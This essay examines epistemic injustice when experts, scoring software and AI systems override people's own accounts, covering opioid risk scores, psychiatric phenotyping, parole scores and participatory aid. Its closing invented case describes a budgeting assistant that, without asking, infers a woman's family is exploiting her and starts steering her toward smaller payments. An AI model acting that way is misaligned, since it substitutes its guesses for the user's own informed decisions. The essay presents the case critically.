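Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say, but reply that they reinterpret people only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This is a good reply for the Linda question, and it would rule out using the method on a woman's account of her marriage. They also cite evidence that people sometimes want machines to follow the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording. That evidence supports interpreting what someone says, but it is poor support for overruling it.

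Other researchers have set β by the difficulty of the question or by the person's expertise. Horter and colleagues object that doubting everyone who faces a tricky question discards good answers along with bad ones. They are right about questions of fact. But when the question is what someone wants, deciding how far to trust people before hearing them has some merit, because nobody can then lower a speaker's credibility for giving an unwelcome answer. The danger in setting β person by person is that a designer could give poor users a lower β without evidence about their reliability, which would create a credibility deficit for all of them even though the formula contains no term for class or sex.

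### Whether there is a true preference to find

Horter and colleagues assume that people hold true preferences, which bias can obscure. Economists who advise governments on welfare often assume the same, and try to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists use the shell's psychology to explain people's errors, but offer no psychology for the agent inside. Infante and colleagues see no reason to believe that this agent exists. If people's actual mental processes do not produce consistent preferences, there may be no underlying process that does.

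An experiment on coffee mugs illustrates the difficulty. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups faced the same choice in different words, so the difference looks irrational, but that does not make either figure mistaken. Defenders of purification can drop the idea of an inner agent and ask only that a person's preferences be consistent, but someone could consistently value the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or any price between.

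Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently, and would pay a little extra for it. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but makes no errors of attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still have no reason that settles whether health or enjoyment matters more, and then he too will feel drawn to whichever food is displayed more prominently.

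The noisy-choice formula handles Joe badly. If the cake is in front on 50 days out of 100, he eats 50 cakes and 50 pieces of fruit. A system that records only what he ate can fit this by giving cake and fruit the same value, or by setting β to zero. The first fit implies that he doesn't care which he eats, and the second that he chooses at random, even though the position of the food completely predicts his choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that designers need richer models of human choice, and a richer model could include position. The designer could then predict Joe perfectly, but would still have to decide whether position is part of what he wants or a source of error, and on a website the designer also decides what goes in front.

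Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, energy companies sell identical gas and electricity on complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to choose the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume that these customers would rather pay less, because ranking tariffs by price does not depend on anyone's judgement. An assistant that points out a cheaper tariff corrects a mistake that the customer can check on her bill.

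There is no equivalent of a price list for the choice between a job and staying at home. If a woman gives the same answer whenever and however an assistant asks, her behaviour gives the designer no reason to attribute a different preference to her. If her answer changes depending on whether the question mentions wages or her children, she may be sincere both times and still undecided. A designer who treats one of those answers as her true preference makes the decision for her.

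## Whether deployed systems commit the same injustice

Some deployed systems estimate things about people that those people could report themselves, such as whether they misuse painkillers. These estimates concern a person's behavior or condition, and seldom preferences such as whether a woman would rather take a job or stay at home. But when someone's account conflicts with an estimate and the people in charge act on the estimate, that person can end up in the position of a villager whose reasons an aid worker sets aside. Philosophers disagree about whether this is testimonial injustice, since a computer program has no prejudices in Fricker's sense, and about who commits it if it is.

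### Opioid risk scores

Doctors and pharmacists in the United States can consult prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases of the opioids and other controlled drugs that patients have received. NarxCare, a commercial system, adds scores to these records that estimate how likely each patient is to misuse opioids. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi recounts how a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn in July 2020 while she was still in poor health. Someone there told her that she might not realise how high some of the scores in her chart were. Pharmacies then refused to serve her too.

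Kathryn knew that she was not addicted and had never misused drugs, but saying so did not help her. In other cases Pozzi mentions, doctors refused patients medication because of a score without telling them it existed, so the patients could not contest it.

Chronic pain, unlike a broken bone, often doesn't show up on any test, so the doctor has to decide whether to believe the patient. Fricker observes that hearers in this position look for "markers of trustworthiness", and that these markers can be bad. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was such a marker. Pozzi argues that doctors now use a patient's risk score as one.

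Pozzi thinks a doctor wrongs a patient by doubting her only if his reason is a bad one, and she thinks the NarxCare score is a bad reason. The company that owns NarxCare does not disclose what goes into the scores or how much each item counts, so nobody outside the company can check them. Her examples of the attributes such systems use include the number of doctors a patient has consulted, traumatic experiences and a criminal record. Because American police watch racial minorities more closely than white people, a criminal record partly reflects how closely someone has been policed. Pozzi also objects to drawing conclusions about a patient from patterns in a population without looking at the patient's particular situation.

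Doctors need population statistics to interpret a blood test, but the statistics are easy to misuse. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 patients misuse opioids. A score flags 40 of these 50 and 190 of the other 950, so it is right about four in five patients in each group. All 190 flagged patients who don't misuse opioids deny misuse, as do 36 of the 40 who do. Of these 226 patients, 190 are telling the truth, so a doctor who took the flag to mean that they were lying would be wrong about 84 per cent of them.

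The evidence that doctors reason this way is indirect. Clinicians told Leichtling and colleagues, whom Pozzi cites, that they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles in the database, except for acute conditions they could verify. But a profile can be worrying because it lists prescriptions from four doctors in one month, which a doctor can ask the patient about, whereas he can't ask her about an undisclosed formula.

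A refusal may also have nothing to do with disbelief. When Pozzi wrote, thirteen states required healthcare workers to consult the databases, and doctors whom the authorities label as overprescribers can face legal action. A doctor who fears legal action might believe everything Kathryn says and still discharge her. He would be treating her badly without giving her word too little weight. Teaching him to listen better would not change his decision, so his case needs a different remedy.

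### When a patient's denial counts as a symptom

Digital phenotyping is the attempt to detect illness from data that phones and other devices collect, such as movements, calls, typing and heart rate. Some of its supporters present it as more objective than psychiatric patients' own accounts. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Slack and Barclay, 2023) examines what happens when the patient disagrees with the result.

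The software can easily be wrong. It might infer depression because someone keeps letting her phone battery run down, or a relapse of schizophrenia because she has stopped going out, when in fact she has broken her leg. Asking her would usually settle the matter, but Slack and Barclay argue that it may not in psychiatry, because staff often treat a patient's denial of illness as part of the illness.

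Their evidence comes from psychiatry without such devices. In studies they cite, patients said staff had ignored their complaints about drug side effects, and sometimes even instructions they had written in advance while well. As a medical student in Munich, Paul Crichton knew of a young man who claimed to be related to the Soviet leader. The psychiatrist attributed the claim to psychosis, but it was true. Staff detained another man, Andrew, who had a history of psychosis, because he was "excessively polite" and had worn a suit to his grandmother's funeral.

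Psychiatrists have a reason to give some denials less weight, since a person with delusions may sincerely say that nothing is wrong. But a psychiatrist who counts a denial as evidence of relapse is making a logical mistake. If denying a relapse makes it more probable, then admitting one must make it less probable, and psychiatrists don't reason like that when a patient says she is becoming ill.

The error rates of existing tools are another reason to listen to patients. Henson and colleagues followed 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 without it for three to six months. They worked out what was normal for each person and looked for days that departed from it. The method caught 89 per cent of relapses (its sensitivity) and raised no alarm in 75 per cent of cases without one (its specificity). Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will relapse in some period. At those rates the software would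 flag 89 of them, along with 225 of the 900 who will not. A flagged patient who said she was not relapsing would have a 72 per cent chance of being right, even before anyone gave her own account any weight.

Slack and Barclay report no case in which a device's data overrode a patient's account. They say that few of these tools have been clinically validated, so their argument is a forecast, based mainly on how staff already treat psychiatric patients. They worry most that staff may come to feel they can detain someone without asking her anything, which would be pre-emptive testimonial injustice if prejudice about psychiatric patients lay behind it. They also think the data could help a patient, because a record of her sleep and movements might support her when she says that a drug is not working.

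Patients have had little part in making the tools that describe them. Gooding and Kariotis, in a review that Slack and Barclay cite, looked at 132 studies of algorithmic tools in mental health care and found that only four had substantially involved people with experience of mental illness. A woman named Holly, who heard voices that she found positive and meaningful, told her psychiatrist about them. He sent her for tests and told her that she was hallucinating. Software that monitored people for voices would presumably treat them as hallucinations too.

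### A parole score and its secrets

In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, the philosophers Symons and Alvarado (2022) discuss Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with an exemplary prison record. The parole board denied him parole, citing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Rodriguez compared his assessment with those of fellow inmates and found one question that seemed to have raised his score. His supervisor agreed and wrote to ask for a reassessment, but this had no effect. The company treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so neither man could prove that the question had raised the score, and Symons and Alvarado admit that nobody else outside the company can either.

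A prisoner can only predict whether he will reoffend, so he has less authority about that than Kathryn has about which pills she takes. He also has an obvious reason to reassure the board, which could reasonably want other evidence. But Rodriguez also gave evidence that something had gone wrong in the calculation, and it was good enough to convince the official who dealt with him directly.

According to Symons and Alvarado, Rodriguez first suffered a hermeneutical injustice, because secrecy kept him from understanding what had happened to him. This label seems wrong, because Rodriguez knew he had been denied parole because of the score and could explain the problem clearly. He lacked information that the company had, about how much each answer counted. The supervisor's case fits Fricker's theory better, because he gave his judgement and the authorities preferred a score they could not examine.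 Even here, a critic would have to show that they gave his judgement less weight than it deserved, and explain why.

Symons and Alvarado also apply the idea to people with some power. In an example they invent, a university dean must decide whether to match another university's offer to an art historian. Software that ranks academics indicates that losing her would not affect the university's reputation. The head of her department protests, but the dean follows the software, which undervalues exhibition catalogues and overvalues citations. Symons and Alvarado argue that if the dean had relied instead on a consultant with a checklist and no knowledge of art history, the mistake would be obvious and the department head could challenge the consultant's criteria. They conclude that the department head has suffered a mild testimonial injustice because of his subordinate position.

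The comparison with the consultant shows that the dean made a bad decision. It is less clear that he did the department head an injustice. Nothing in the example suggests that he is prejudiced against department heads, and he may have believed the sales pitch. If every manager who trusts the wrong expert commits testimonial injustice, the term no longer distinguishes what happened to Tom Robinson from ordinary bad management.

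### Who commits the wrong

A scoring formula cannot be prejudiced, so if testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer, that hearer must be among the people who design the score, require its use or act on it.

The doctor is often the person least likely to be at fault, since believing an inaccurate score is the same sort of innocent error as that of the specialist in Fricker's example, who trusted a misleading web listing. Commentators on Pozzi's article raised a similar objection, that she had described automation bias, the tendency to trust automated results too much. They also complained that she idealised ordinary medicine, where doctors disbelieved patients long before there were scores. *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) replies that the equivalence with ordinary disbelief is misguided and that more than automation bias is involved.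 Pozzi's original article had already mentioned that doctors underrate the pain of women and black patients. She argued there that a score is different because no single doctor can correct it, while a fair-minded colleague can correct one prejudiced doctor.

In *Privilege Under Review*, the philosopher Patrik Hummel (2026) takes the objection further. He argues that critics who presume without evidence that a clinician has committed epistemic injustice are themselves assigning credibility by supposition, which the theory condemns, so the charge can be self-defeating. He notes that researchers have seldom investigated how often clinicians discount what patients say because of prejudice. Automation bias is better documented, but a doctor who would believe the computer over any patient, rich or poor, isn't doing so out of prejudice against the poor.

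Hummel adds that people can care about a matter without knowing much about it. He borrows an example from Morten Byskov, in which airline passengers have a strong interest in a safe flight but mostly don't know how to fly the plane. The comparison is fair when the question is whether a patient will become addicted in two years' time, but not when it is whether she has been taking more tablets than her doctor prescribed, because she is the person most likely to know that.

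Hummel sides with the critics on NarxCare itself. He cites researchers who found too little evidence to support its wide use and found that it gave marginalised patients inflated scores. Cochran and colleagues compared one measure from the system with a World Health Organization screening test for drug use, and found that the patients the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. The screening test is a questionnaire, so the researchers were checking the score against what patients said. People may be franker with a researcher than with a doctor who controls their prescription, but a hospital can hardly accept patients' answers as the standard for testing a score and then give those answers no weight when they conflict with it.

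Hummel concludes that NarxCare involves epistemic injustice because it is inaccurate. By his own standard, inaccuracy alone is not enough. If the score is inaccurate, patients know something relevant that doctors are discounting, but he has not shown that prejudice is the reason, or identified anything else that would make the error unjust. He needs to appeal to the unequal distribution of the errors and the way people have responded to it. If a company and the state officials who require its product learn that the errors fall mainly on disabled people and minorities, and change nothing, they are holding on to a false picture of those groups despite the evidence. That comes close to prejudice in Fricker's sense, though the motive may be money rather than ill will.

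Another possibility is that the institution commits the wrong, even if no individual in it is prejudiced. Pozzi quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who says that exclusion becomes structural when institutions shut people out "without anyone having to decide to do so". A hospital that requires doctors to consult a score, and gives patients no way to correct it, fits this description. This practice would also count as testimonial injustice on Perrine's account, which does not require prejudice. Whether Kathryn suffered testimonial injustice therefore depends partly on the definition. Either way, the company could disclose the formula and the hospital could hear her appeal, while the doctor could do neither.

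Symons and Alvarado argue that it makes sense to ask what a technology adds to an injustice, even if the technology did not start it. They compare the technology to a loaded gun brought into a bar fight, which did not start the fight but will cause different injuries than fists or knives would. Their comparison responds to technologists who sometimes say that the mathematics is neutral and that any injustice comes from society.

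It is harder to say what would follow if the scores were accurate. Pozzi writes in her doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2024), that a score is central to how the doctor judges a patient's credibility whether or not it is accurate in her case. That is true, but an accurate score is evidence, and a doctor who became somewhat more doubtful of a patient's denial because of it would be doing what Fricker asks of hearers. He would still have to hear the patient out, since she may know something the score leaves out, such as that she changed doctors because the first one retired.

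Hummel also suggests that even a real epistemic injustice might sometimes be worth accepting for the sake of other goods, as doctors sometimes treat a patient against her will because the benefit is proven. On this view, a score that prevented many overdoses could be worth using even if it led doctors to disbelieve some honest patients. He does not claim that any existing system meets this condition. He thinks accuracy is the right test only after people have settled what a system is for. If a monitoring programme reduces prescriptions, fewer prescriptions may gradually become the goal, and patients in pain should have a say in whether it does.

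Hummel acknowledges a difficulty with his demand for evidence. Patients with fibromyalgia have widespread pain, but the usual tests find nothing. If a hospital accepted only test results as evidence that doctors were wrongly disbelieving these patients, their complaints could never succeed. Hummel answers that people can broaden what they count as evidence but still need some. Here, sensible evidence would include patients' accounts of how doctors treated them, and whether a later diagnosis supported what they said.

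### Profiling that keeps people apart

Rodriguez worked out what might be wrong with his score because he lived among other people who had scores. Milano and Prunkl write in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that most people subject to profiling have no such neighbours. By profiling they mean the automated inference of information about a person from her data, which websites use to choose the advertisements, news and search results she sees. Unlike people at a seminar, who all hear the same talk and know who else heard it, a person watching videos that a website picked for her has little idea what anyone else is watching. Milano and Prunkl call this condition epistemic fragmentation.

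Milano and Prunkl connect fragmentation with the case of Carmita Wood. Lin Farley, who ran the women's section at Cornell, had been discussing unwanted advances with the students in her seminar, and Wood came to understand her experience by talking to Farley. Milano and Prunkl think fragmentation can interfere with this process in several ways. People who never compare experiences may not form a concept in the first place. A concept that a group has formed may not reach decision-makers, as when a social media company moderates posts by categories its users had no part in writing. And a woman who knows what discrimination is may not realise that it is happening to her.

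Job advertisements are an example of this last problem. Researchers found that people who set their gender to female in Google's advertising settings saw fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs. A woman who sees only badly paid jobs can't tell whether everybody sees the same ones. If a program rejects her application for a better job, the employer may point to a missing qualification, and she may accept this explanation even though the program rejects women like her at an unusually high rate.

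Like Rodriguez, this woman mostly lacks information. She has the concept of sex discrimination and would use it if she could see the statistics. The argument for hermeneutical injustice is stronger where the program's categories are new. Milano and Prunkl say that Facebook's news feed sorts its users by fine-grained similarities that often match no familiar social group. People disadvantaged by such a category would have no name for what they had in common and no way to find one another. But it would be odd to say that others had kept this group from shaping shared concepts, since nobody, including its members, knew it was a group.

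Milano and Prunkl grant that the internet has also made it much easier for marginalised people to meet others like themselves, and that privacy can help people explore ideas. They don't measure whether profiled people understand their own situation less well than others do, so the overall effect remains unknown.

Profiling could also produce the preferences that outsiders later diagnose. If a website shows a poor woman only cleaning jobs, she will click on cleaning jobs, and a system that infers preferences from clicks will record cleaning as her preference. An official who saw the data might conclude that she had lowered her expectations. But she may only have been choosing from the jobs she was shown, and neither the website nor the official has asked her what she would choose from a longer list.

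### What scale changes

Individual doctors misjudge patients too, but they don't all misjudge the same ones. If a doctor and two pharmacists each wrongly refuse one honest patient in five, and their errors are independent, all three will refuse only one honest patient in 125. Most patients refused by one will get help from another. If all three follow the same score, and it is wrong about one honest patient in five, none of them will help those patients. The average number of refusals is the same, but they all fall on a fifth of honest patients. Kathryn's case has this pattern, since the pharmacies refused her after the hospital did.

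This comparison makes human judgement look better than it is, because doctors who share a stereotype also tend to misjudge the same patients. A shared formula can be easier to correct than a shared stereotype. Milano and Prunkl describe a health-care program in the United States that rated black patients as less at risk than equally ill white patients. It estimated how ill people were from the cost of their care over a year, and black patients had used less care because they had less access to it. The patients did not know about the program, but scientists discovered the error through routine checks on data from a large hospital. Because the error lay in one rule, changing it would help every patient at once. The stereotypes of a thousand doctors cannot be checked in a comparable way. Hummel thinks that accurate and well-tested systems could even counteract clinicians' prejudices.

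Using these systems at scale also leaves people with no one to persuade who can change the decision. Tom Robinson had no real chance of persuading his jury, but he was at least speaking to the people who would decide. Rodriguez persuaded his supervisor, but the supervisor could not change the score. Pozzi, drawing on Symons and Alvarado, calls this lack of recourse a "contestability vacuum". It results from how institutions use the systems. A parole board could let prisoners take their objections to someone with the power to set a score aside. None of these philosophers counts how many appeals against such scores succeed, or how many people have no way to appeal.

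Widely used systems may also fix concepts in place, which Hardalupas (2024) calls epistemic calcification in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*. Developers usually train a diagnostic program on examples that people have already labelled, so the program can only choose among those labels. Hardalupas describes how people who stayed ill after COVID-19 found that doctors had no category for their condition, and collected their own evidence until others recognised "Long COVID". Doctors were slow to accept it, but a doctor can learn a new diagnosis from a patient. A program trained before the patients did this work would have kept sorting them under the old labels, in every clinic that used it, until somebody retrained it. Hardalupas offers this as an account of how such systems tend to work. Researchers could measure how long a program's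 labels stay in use after the people it describes have changed their concepts.

A recorded misjudgement can also lead to another. Slack and Barclay cite Anastasia Scrutton's observation that psychiatric diagnoses are "sticky", because staff who read an old diagnosis interpret new behaviour in the light of it. A score may have the same effect, with more authority and less explanation. The opioid case could be worse, because the patient's attempt to get help may count against her. If one doctor turns a woman away, she will probably try another, and the number of doctors she has consulted is among the attributes Pozzi lists. The second doctor might then see a higher score than the first did, partly because the first refused her. Researchers could find out how often this happens by following patients' scores after a refusal, but they would need access to the scores and, to be sure of the cause,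 to the formula, which the company keeps secret.

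## What epistemic humility would require of aid workers, researchers and AI developers

Fricker's remedy for testimonial injustice starts with hearers correcting their own judgement, as a doctor who has misjudged a patient can. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that hearers perceive speakers as more or less trustworthy, and that experience trains this perception. Hearers with the virtue of testimonial justice keep retraining it. They ask how the speaker's identity and their own may be affecting their judgement, and when they suspect prejudice, they give the speaker more credibility to make up for it. If the speaker is struggling to put something into words, they take more time, look for other evidence and put off judging. This is one form of epistemic humility, which means acting as though one may have misjudged another person's reasons or reliability.

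Getting to know someone can reduce a listener's prejudice without any deliberate correction. An interviewer who finds a farmer's accent off-putting may stop noticing it after a month in his village, but survey teams seldom stay that long.

### Whether people can correct themselves

People can be influenced by prejudices they do not believe. In one of Fricker's examples, a feminist who is convinced that the sexes are equal still distrusts women who run for office. If she examined her beliefs, she would find nothing to correct. In *Epistemic Identities* (2010), the philosopher Linda Alcoff doubted that conscious effort is enough to undo a bias that its holder does not notice.

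In *There's No (Testimonial) Justice* (2016), Benjamin Sherman argued that people generally think their current judgements of others' credibility are about right, since otherwise they would already have changed them. Someone who resolves to correct her prejudiced judgements will therefore find few that seem to need it. The effort could even backfire, because someone who believes she has become a fair listener has a new reason to trust her doubts about what other people say.

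Fricker grants that nobody fully acquires the virtue of testimonial justice. She also doesn't say how much credibility a listener should add to correct for prejudice. An interviewer who thinks villagers give their true reasons half the time, when they actually do so nine times in ten, cannot work out the size of her mistake by reflecting on it.

### Narayan's two rules

Uma Narayan's *Working Together Across Difference* (1988) is less ambitious. It gives two rules to sympathetic outsiders who work in political groups with insiders, her term for people who live under some form of oppression. Methodological humility requires an outsider to act on the assumption that she may be missing something, and that an insider's apparent mistake might make sense to someone who knew the context better. Methodological caution requires an outsider who still disagrees to criticise the insider's view without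 dismissing the insider's whole outlook, or seeming to.

An outsider can follow both rules without detecting her own prejudice, because she assumes that she may be missing something whether or not she feels biased. A nutrition officer who follows the first rule will check the price of sorghum before she writes that a family is wasting its flour. If she follows the second, she will tell a mother that her daughter is underweight, but she won't tell the mother that she doesn't value her daughters.

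The rules allow criticism, which matters to Narayan. As Yap recounts in *Hidden Costs of Inquiry*, Narayan objects to what she calls the anthropological perspective, in which Westerners take an interest in other cultures but refrain from judging them morally. Such outsiders give little help to women trying to change those cultures from within.

An outsider can sincerely follow both rules and still never change her mind, because she can admit that she may be missing something without knowing what would count as finding it. She may not even know what to ask. Yap calls this meta-ignorance, and gives the example of people who have never had to think about whether a building is accessible. An essay published by IDR, an Indian online journal about development, argues that outsiders often diagnose a problem correctly because they have not grown used to it, but wrongly assume that they therefore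 understand it. For example, an official may correctly see that a village's children aren't learning without knowing why their parents keep them at home. He should be humble about the parents' reasons, but he has no cause to doubt the test results.

### How far to defer

Some philosophers ask outsiders to go further and accept what marginalised people say about their situation. In *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, Chamberlain (2024) describes teaching philosophy in an English prison, where a man he calls Nick told him it was a real injustice that the prison had not offered him a boiled egg in several years. Chamberlain believed him, though he would not have called it an injustice himself. He discusses Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams, who argue that people outside a marginalised group have a duty to defer to its members about their experience of being marginalised, unless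 there is a strong reason not to. Chamberlain extends this duty to philosophers, who usually pride themselves on taking nothing on trust. He thinks they should begin by trusting people like Nick and then examine the belief with them over a long period.

Beginning with trust is a good policy because a philosopher who provisionally accepts Nick's claim has a reason to find out why eggs mattered to him, while one who rejects it at once does not. Sen's point about contentment still applies, though. If Nick had said he didn't mind about the eggs, that would not have shown that the prison's food was adequate.

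Deferring to people's own accounts also means deciding whose accounts to follow, because people in the same position disagree. Lemay (2023), in *Engaged Solidaristic Research*, gives an example from fieldwork with women's rights activists in Senegal in 2019. Lemay had learned about the Senegalese MeToo movement from mainstream media and from activists living abroad, whose concerns differed from those of rural and poorer women. Lemay had also expected to study links with international organisations, but the activists in Senegal cared much more about local and national struggles against violence. A researcher who deferred to the first accounts they heard would have favoured the best-connected people over rural and poorer women.

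Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade* that standpoint theory, the philosophical tradition people often cite when they recommend deference, does not hold that marginalised people automatically know better. On Tilton's view, men can achieve a feminist standpoint, and white people a black feminist one. Outsiders therefore cannot excuse their ignorance by saying that a subject is not theirs to understand, as an aid worker might by answering every question with "ask the community".

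### Remedies in institutions

*Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012), by Elizabeth Anderson, compares individual virtue with private charity. Charity helps some poor people, but ending mass poverty requires changing economic institutions, and Anderson thinks the same is true of injustices that institutions produce. Not all of these injustices come from prejudice. According to *Doing epistemic justice in sustainable development*, by Cummings, Dhewa and colleagues, Anderson thinks that groups also favour their own shared picture of reality. Colleagues who eat lunch together come to agree about what is obvious, and they find anyone who disagrees less credible. If so, hiring people from outside the group will do more than telling each colleague to listen better.

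An agency can also keep count of its caseworkers' misjudgments, which they cannot easily do alone. Suppose it records every explanation that a caseworker doubts and later finds out which were true. If 30 of the 40 villagers he doubted were telling the truth, but only 10 of the 40 townspeople, he has probably been quicker to doubt villagers. This partly answers Sherman, because a manager can see the effects of a prejudice that the caseworker hasn't noticed.

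Experience in development supports Anderson. Cummings and colleagues, who describe themselves as practitioners first and researchers second, say that over thirty years a few champions have repeatedly promoted questions such as the status of local knowledge, and that interest faded each time as the champions grew old and the field moved on. Fricker herself, in her interview with ATD Fourth World, calls listening skills essential for social workers and doctors, but says the design of institutional procedures matters more.

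Anderson's answer raises the question of who will make the institutions change. Lemay borrows Jay Drydyk's idea of countervailing power, under which a community that researchers have let down can trigger an investigation. A local ethics board might hold that power, but local boards have their own prejudices and politics. In Lemay's example, a Missouri board might block a study of unsafe abortions even though local women's groups wanted the study. Lemay adds that universities reward quick publication, which discourages the slow collaboration that such accountability requires.

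### Merging of Knowledge

ATD Fourth World tries to build humility into a procedure it calls the Merging of Knowledge, which it developed in the 1990s with people living in poverty, university researchers and its own full-time volunteers.

1. People with experience of poverty, practitioners such as social workers, and academics form separate groups of peers.
2. Each group works on the same question by itself, with enough time and support for people who find it hard to read or to speak in meetings.
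3. The groups meet, present what they have concluded and question one another.
4. They look for the points on which they agree and disagree, and write up the results together.

The separate groups matter because people may say things to their neighbours that they would withhold from an official. Each group also arrives at the joint meeting with a shared position, so nobody has to contradict a professor alone. ATD and researchers at the University of Oxford used this approach in six countries to ask what poverty is, and published the results in 2019. The dimensions of poverty they agreed on included low income and lack of decent work, but also mistreatment by institutions and other people's failure to recognise what poor people contribute. A household survey based on income and assets would miss the last two.

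Fricker endorses research of this kind because, she argues, nobody can imagine from outside what the pressures of poverty are like, as long as it does not simply overburden the people who take part. Yap, following Nora Berenstain, describes how educating others burdens marginalised people. The work is unpaid, people who refuse it seem difficult, and those who agree are often disbelieved. Yap's example is the university diversity committee, whose members give up time that colleagues spend on the research that earns promotion. Academics are paid to take part in merging knowledge, so a fair project pays the other participants too.

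Yap also warns that institutions treat a few people as authentic representatives of their group, even when those people say they speak only for themselves. Participants whom ATD has known for years are unlikely to be typical of people in poverty. They may be more confident and may have learned ATD's vocabulary.

### Participation that changes nothing

In 2001, Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari edited the best-known attack on participatory methods, the essay collection *Participation: The New Tyranny?* They asked whether participatory projects override the ways people already make decisions, strengthen whoever dominates the meetings, and crowd out other methods. One contributor, the anthropologist David Mosse, had worked on a farming project in western India. He argued that the villagers' needs recorded by the project largely reflected what it could supply, because villagers had learned what was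 worth asking for. Staff could then present their own plan as a response to local demand.

An agency can misreport people's preferences without anyone lying. If an agency that only drills wells holds meetings in 100 villages, it may well hear 100 requests for a well, including some from villages that would rather have a nurse. The requests are sincere, since a well is better than nothing, but they show only that people would accept a well. The agency may still report that 100 communities identified water as their priority.

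The criticism applies to some participatory projects more than others, and one way to tell them apart is to ask what the participants could have changed. In the Merging of Knowledge, they can change the answer but may not have helped choose the question. In the well agency's meetings, they can change only the site of the well. Lemay cites Andrea Cornwall and Mari Fujita's warning that researchers may "ventriloquize" vulnerable people, and wants safeguards for communities that include a right to refuse the research altogether.

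### When villagers decide who is poor

In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), the economists Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested what happens when residents help decide who receives aid. They randomly assigned 640 Indonesian villages and neighbourhoods to one of three ways of choosing which households should receive a one-off payment of about three dollars. In some, officials used a formula to predict each household's consumption from its possessions and housing. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. In the rest, residents made a ranking and officials used the formula to check the households near the bottom.

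The researchers had already surveyed households' consumption, so they could count each method's errors. They defined "poor" as living on less than two dollars a day, adjusted for local prices. By that definition, the formula misclassified about 30 per cent of households, and the methods that involved residents misclassified about 33 per cent. The difference was too small to have much effect on poverty in a typical programme. Residents were clearly more satisfied and complained less where they had done the ranking.

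The researchers invited only village leaders to some of the meetings to test critics' concern that leaders would favour their relatives, and found no sign that they did. The residents seem instead to have meant something different by "poor". They considered how much a household could earn as well as how much it consumed, so a widow's household could rank as poorer than its spending suggested. Their rankings also matched households' rankings of themselves better than the formula did.

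Part of the three-point gap is therefore an error only if consumption is the right measure of poverty, which is one of the things the villagers and economists disagreed about. Humility does not require the economists to give up their measure, because a ministry that has to compare villages needs a common one. A ranking made in one village cannot be used to tell whether its poorest household is poorer than the next village's. But the ministry should not report the villagers' disagreement as a mistake.

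The experiment gives only limited reason for optimism about larger programmes. Leaders had little reason to cheat because only three dollars were at stake. Ranking was also tiring, and residents ranked households less accurately late in the meeting. A majority could also use such a meeting to leave out neighbours it dislikes.

### Tests that an outsider can fail

An outsider who claims to be humble has shown nothing unless some conduct would prove the claim false. Four questions can do this when he makes a claim about someone's reasons or wants:

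1. Did anyone ask the person, somewhere she could answer safely?
2. Could any answer have changed the diagnosis?
3. Would the outsider doubt a well-off person who gave the same account?
4. Who pays if the diagnosis is wrong, and does that person have a say?

Asking people about their own preferences is the easiest of these requirements to check. A file fails this requirement if it explains a woman's motives but contains no record of a conversation with her. A diagnosis based only on a woman's lack of protest also fails, and Agarwal made this complaint about Sen's diagnosis.

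The next test is whether the outsider can write down, before the interview, which answers would lead him to drop his diagnosis. If he cannot think of any, he should not interview the woman. This test also guards against what Veli Mitova, as Cummings and colleagues report, calls explanatory injustice, in which we explain someone's belief by a stereotype about people like her and ignore the reasoning that led her to it. Mitova criticizes the common habit of attributing women leaders' decisions to emotion. An outsider who thinks "She says that because she is poor" does the same thing, and he could explain any answer she gave that way.

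To check whether its caseworkers would judge well-off people the same way, an agency could remove names, addresses and occupations from some case notes and ask a second caseworker to judge them. Yap recommends José Medina's technique of looking at how people treat a similar problem elsewhere, which does not require case notes. For example, an official who thinks a villager gives too much to her brother's family could ask himself what he thinks of colleagues who pay for their parents' care.

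Outsiders need to ask how much harm their mistakes would do, because they seldom suffer it themselves. Let a stand for the harm of overruling someone who is right, and b for the harm of leaving alone someone who is mistaken. An outsider who wants to do as little harm as possible should overrule her only when the probability that she is mistaken exceeds a ÷ (a + b). Suppose an official is considering putting a woman's benefits under her brother's control, and doing this wrongly would be nine times as bad as wrongly leaving her alone. He needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that she cannot manage the money. If he starts out 90 per cent confident that she can, his evidence has to be more than 81 times as probable if she can't as if she can. An unpaid bill is not strong enough evidence for that. A slight suspicion is enough to justify reminding her about the bill, because a reminder would do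 almost no harm even if she had remembered it.

An official deciding whether to take control of someone's benefits could make two mistakes: taking control from a person who can manage the money, or leaving it with a person who can't. The decision depends on who estimates how bad each mistake would be. An official who has never lost control of his own money may think losing it is a minor inconvenience. He can ask people who depend on benefits how bad each mistake would be, as GiveWell asked people in Ghana and Kenya how they valued lives and income.

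### The same tests for AI systems

In an invented case, a woman uses an assistant on her phone to track her money. Every month she sends a third of her wages to her brother, and she has twice asked how to make the rest last until payday. The assistant infers that her family is taking advantage of her and starts to suggest smaller payments, without asking her about them. If it asked, she might say that her brother is buying land in both their names.

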